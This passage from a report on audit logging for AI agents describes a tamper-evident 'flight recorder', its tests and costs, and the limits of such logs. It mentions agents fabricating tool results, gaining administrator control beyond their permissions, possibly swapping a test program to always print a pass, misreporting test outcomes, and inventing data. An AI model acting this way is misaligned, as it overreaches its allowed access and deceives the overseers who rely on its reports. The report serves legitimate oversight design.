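Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log of this kind for agents and measured what it costs. Their software intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- which automatic rules checked it, and their verdicts
- whether a person approved it, who that was and what they saw
- the command that actually ran
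- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or live system
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- which other agent had requested the action, if any

Many of these fields would have helped in the disputes over the PocketOS deletion and the AWS outage, where nobody outside the companies knows whether a person approved the command. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that approvers sign for the specific action, since anyone could type a name into an ordinary text field.

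The recorder's designers deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, arguing that it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something the provider forbids customers to log. The recorder is therefore much better at showing what an agent did than why. An operator who wanted evidence of the agent's reasons would also have to keep the session log.

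The recorder links its entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, of 100 in most of the tests. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. An auditor can use the tree to check that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 with about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries. The recorder then links the batches:

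Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the current batch and Rₜ₋₁ is the linked value from the previous batch. The software publishes each Rₜ, but none of the entries' contents, on a public blockchain, which serves as the copy held elsewhere. Operators can encrypt the entries and give an auditor the keys to only a few of them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events, trying each kind of change at ten positions. The table shows how often the recorder detected each kind of change.

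| Change | Hash chain alone | Chain and Merkle trees | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle trees detected these changes because the recorder had already stored the original hash in the batch. Neither method could detect a second version with correctly calculated hashes, the same problem as with the fully rewritten payment log, and only the published hashes revealed it.

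The recorder used 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. Preparing a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took around 30 milliseconds, but software could do this in the background. Most tool calls take much longer than any of these delays, so speed is not a serious objection to using the recorder.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate, using assumed fees, that publishing hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent takes one action a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

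The researchers also tested whether separate fields made the log easier to search. In an artificial incident, a plain text search for the automatic rule that had checked a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them correct. A search of the relevant field returned only the correct entry. This is limited evidence, because the researchers planted the incident, wrote the searches and compared their system with a very basic log. An experienced investigator would probably have refined the text search.

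Most operators may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and that companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may find it simpler to rely on that. They didn't test these alternatives against their own system. A public blockchain is more useful when the parties had no chance to agree in advance on whom to trust, as with an agent's operator and the victim of a break-in. Even then, the victim would need the operator to hand over the entries, because nobody can recover an entry from its hash.

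### Why the agent should not write its own record

A tamper-evident log can show whether an entry has changed since it was written, but not whether it was true, because a false entry also gets a valid hash. If OpenAI had kept its July transcripts in a hash chain, the false tool results that agents created would probably have passed all the chain's checks.

Such a log can also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and that the log alone can't reveal an event that somebody suppressed before the recorder hashed its batch. Once an attacker controls the computer that runs the recorder, new entries can't be trusted.

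These weaknesses are a good reason to have the tool or the network write the record instead of the agent. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed all its tests, but the test server's log shows three failures. The log is better evidence because the server isn't responsible for finishing the task or scored on the result. The server also logs the failures even if the agent records nothing. GitLab partly follows this approach by having its AI gateway generate the audit events.

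The recorder must be somewhere the agent can't change. An agent with shell access might replace a testing program with one that always prints a pass, and a recorder that copied the output would store the false result. Agents at OpenAI gained administrator control of a server they were only supposed to download packages from, so a log kept there would not have been independent of them.

Network records help trace actions that bypass the agent's usual tools. If every connection must go through a monitored gateway, the gateway can log a request whether the agent used an approved connector or a script it had just written. But much internet traffic is encrypted, so the gateway may record only the destination, the time and the amount of data unless the operator configures it to decrypt the contents. It would also not record a command that deleted files on the agent's own machine.

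Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually prove that a recording gateway was running a published, unmodified program, so an outsider could check the gateway without trusting its operator. The researchers haven't built this, and it would leave some risks, such as a stolen hardware key.

### Summaries and raw logs

Keeping only an AI-written summary of a long session log risks losing details of what the agent decided. The TMAP8 project kept machine-readable logs of its agents' sessions and also had AI write readable summaries. Bhave and colleagues found that the summaries shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions "in notable ways", but they don't say how often this happened or give examples.

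In one episode from the project, Bhave and colleagues asked an agent to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points, invented others, and expressed no doubt about the result, so they had to do the job by hand. A summary stating that the agent had extracted the measurements would have given no sign of these errors. The raw log might not have revealed the invented points either, but it would at least have contained the numbers, which someone could have checked against the graph.

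Bhave and colleagues suggest improving the summaries by adding instructions to preserve important decisions and prompts. This may help, but their agents overlooked written instructions in long sessions, where summaries are most needed. A summary is still useful for finding the right part of a log, as long as the log exists to check the summary against.

Raw logs can make a code repository unwieldy. The second TMAP8 test case alone took about 70 commits. Bhave and colleagues propose keeping full logs of recent work and "simplified or compressed" versions of older ones. Ordinary file compression keeps every word, but simplifying a log removes some of it, possibly including a step that an investigator later needs. A project could instead move old logs to cheaper storage and leave a hash of each one in the repository, so that anyone who retrieves a log can check that it is the original.
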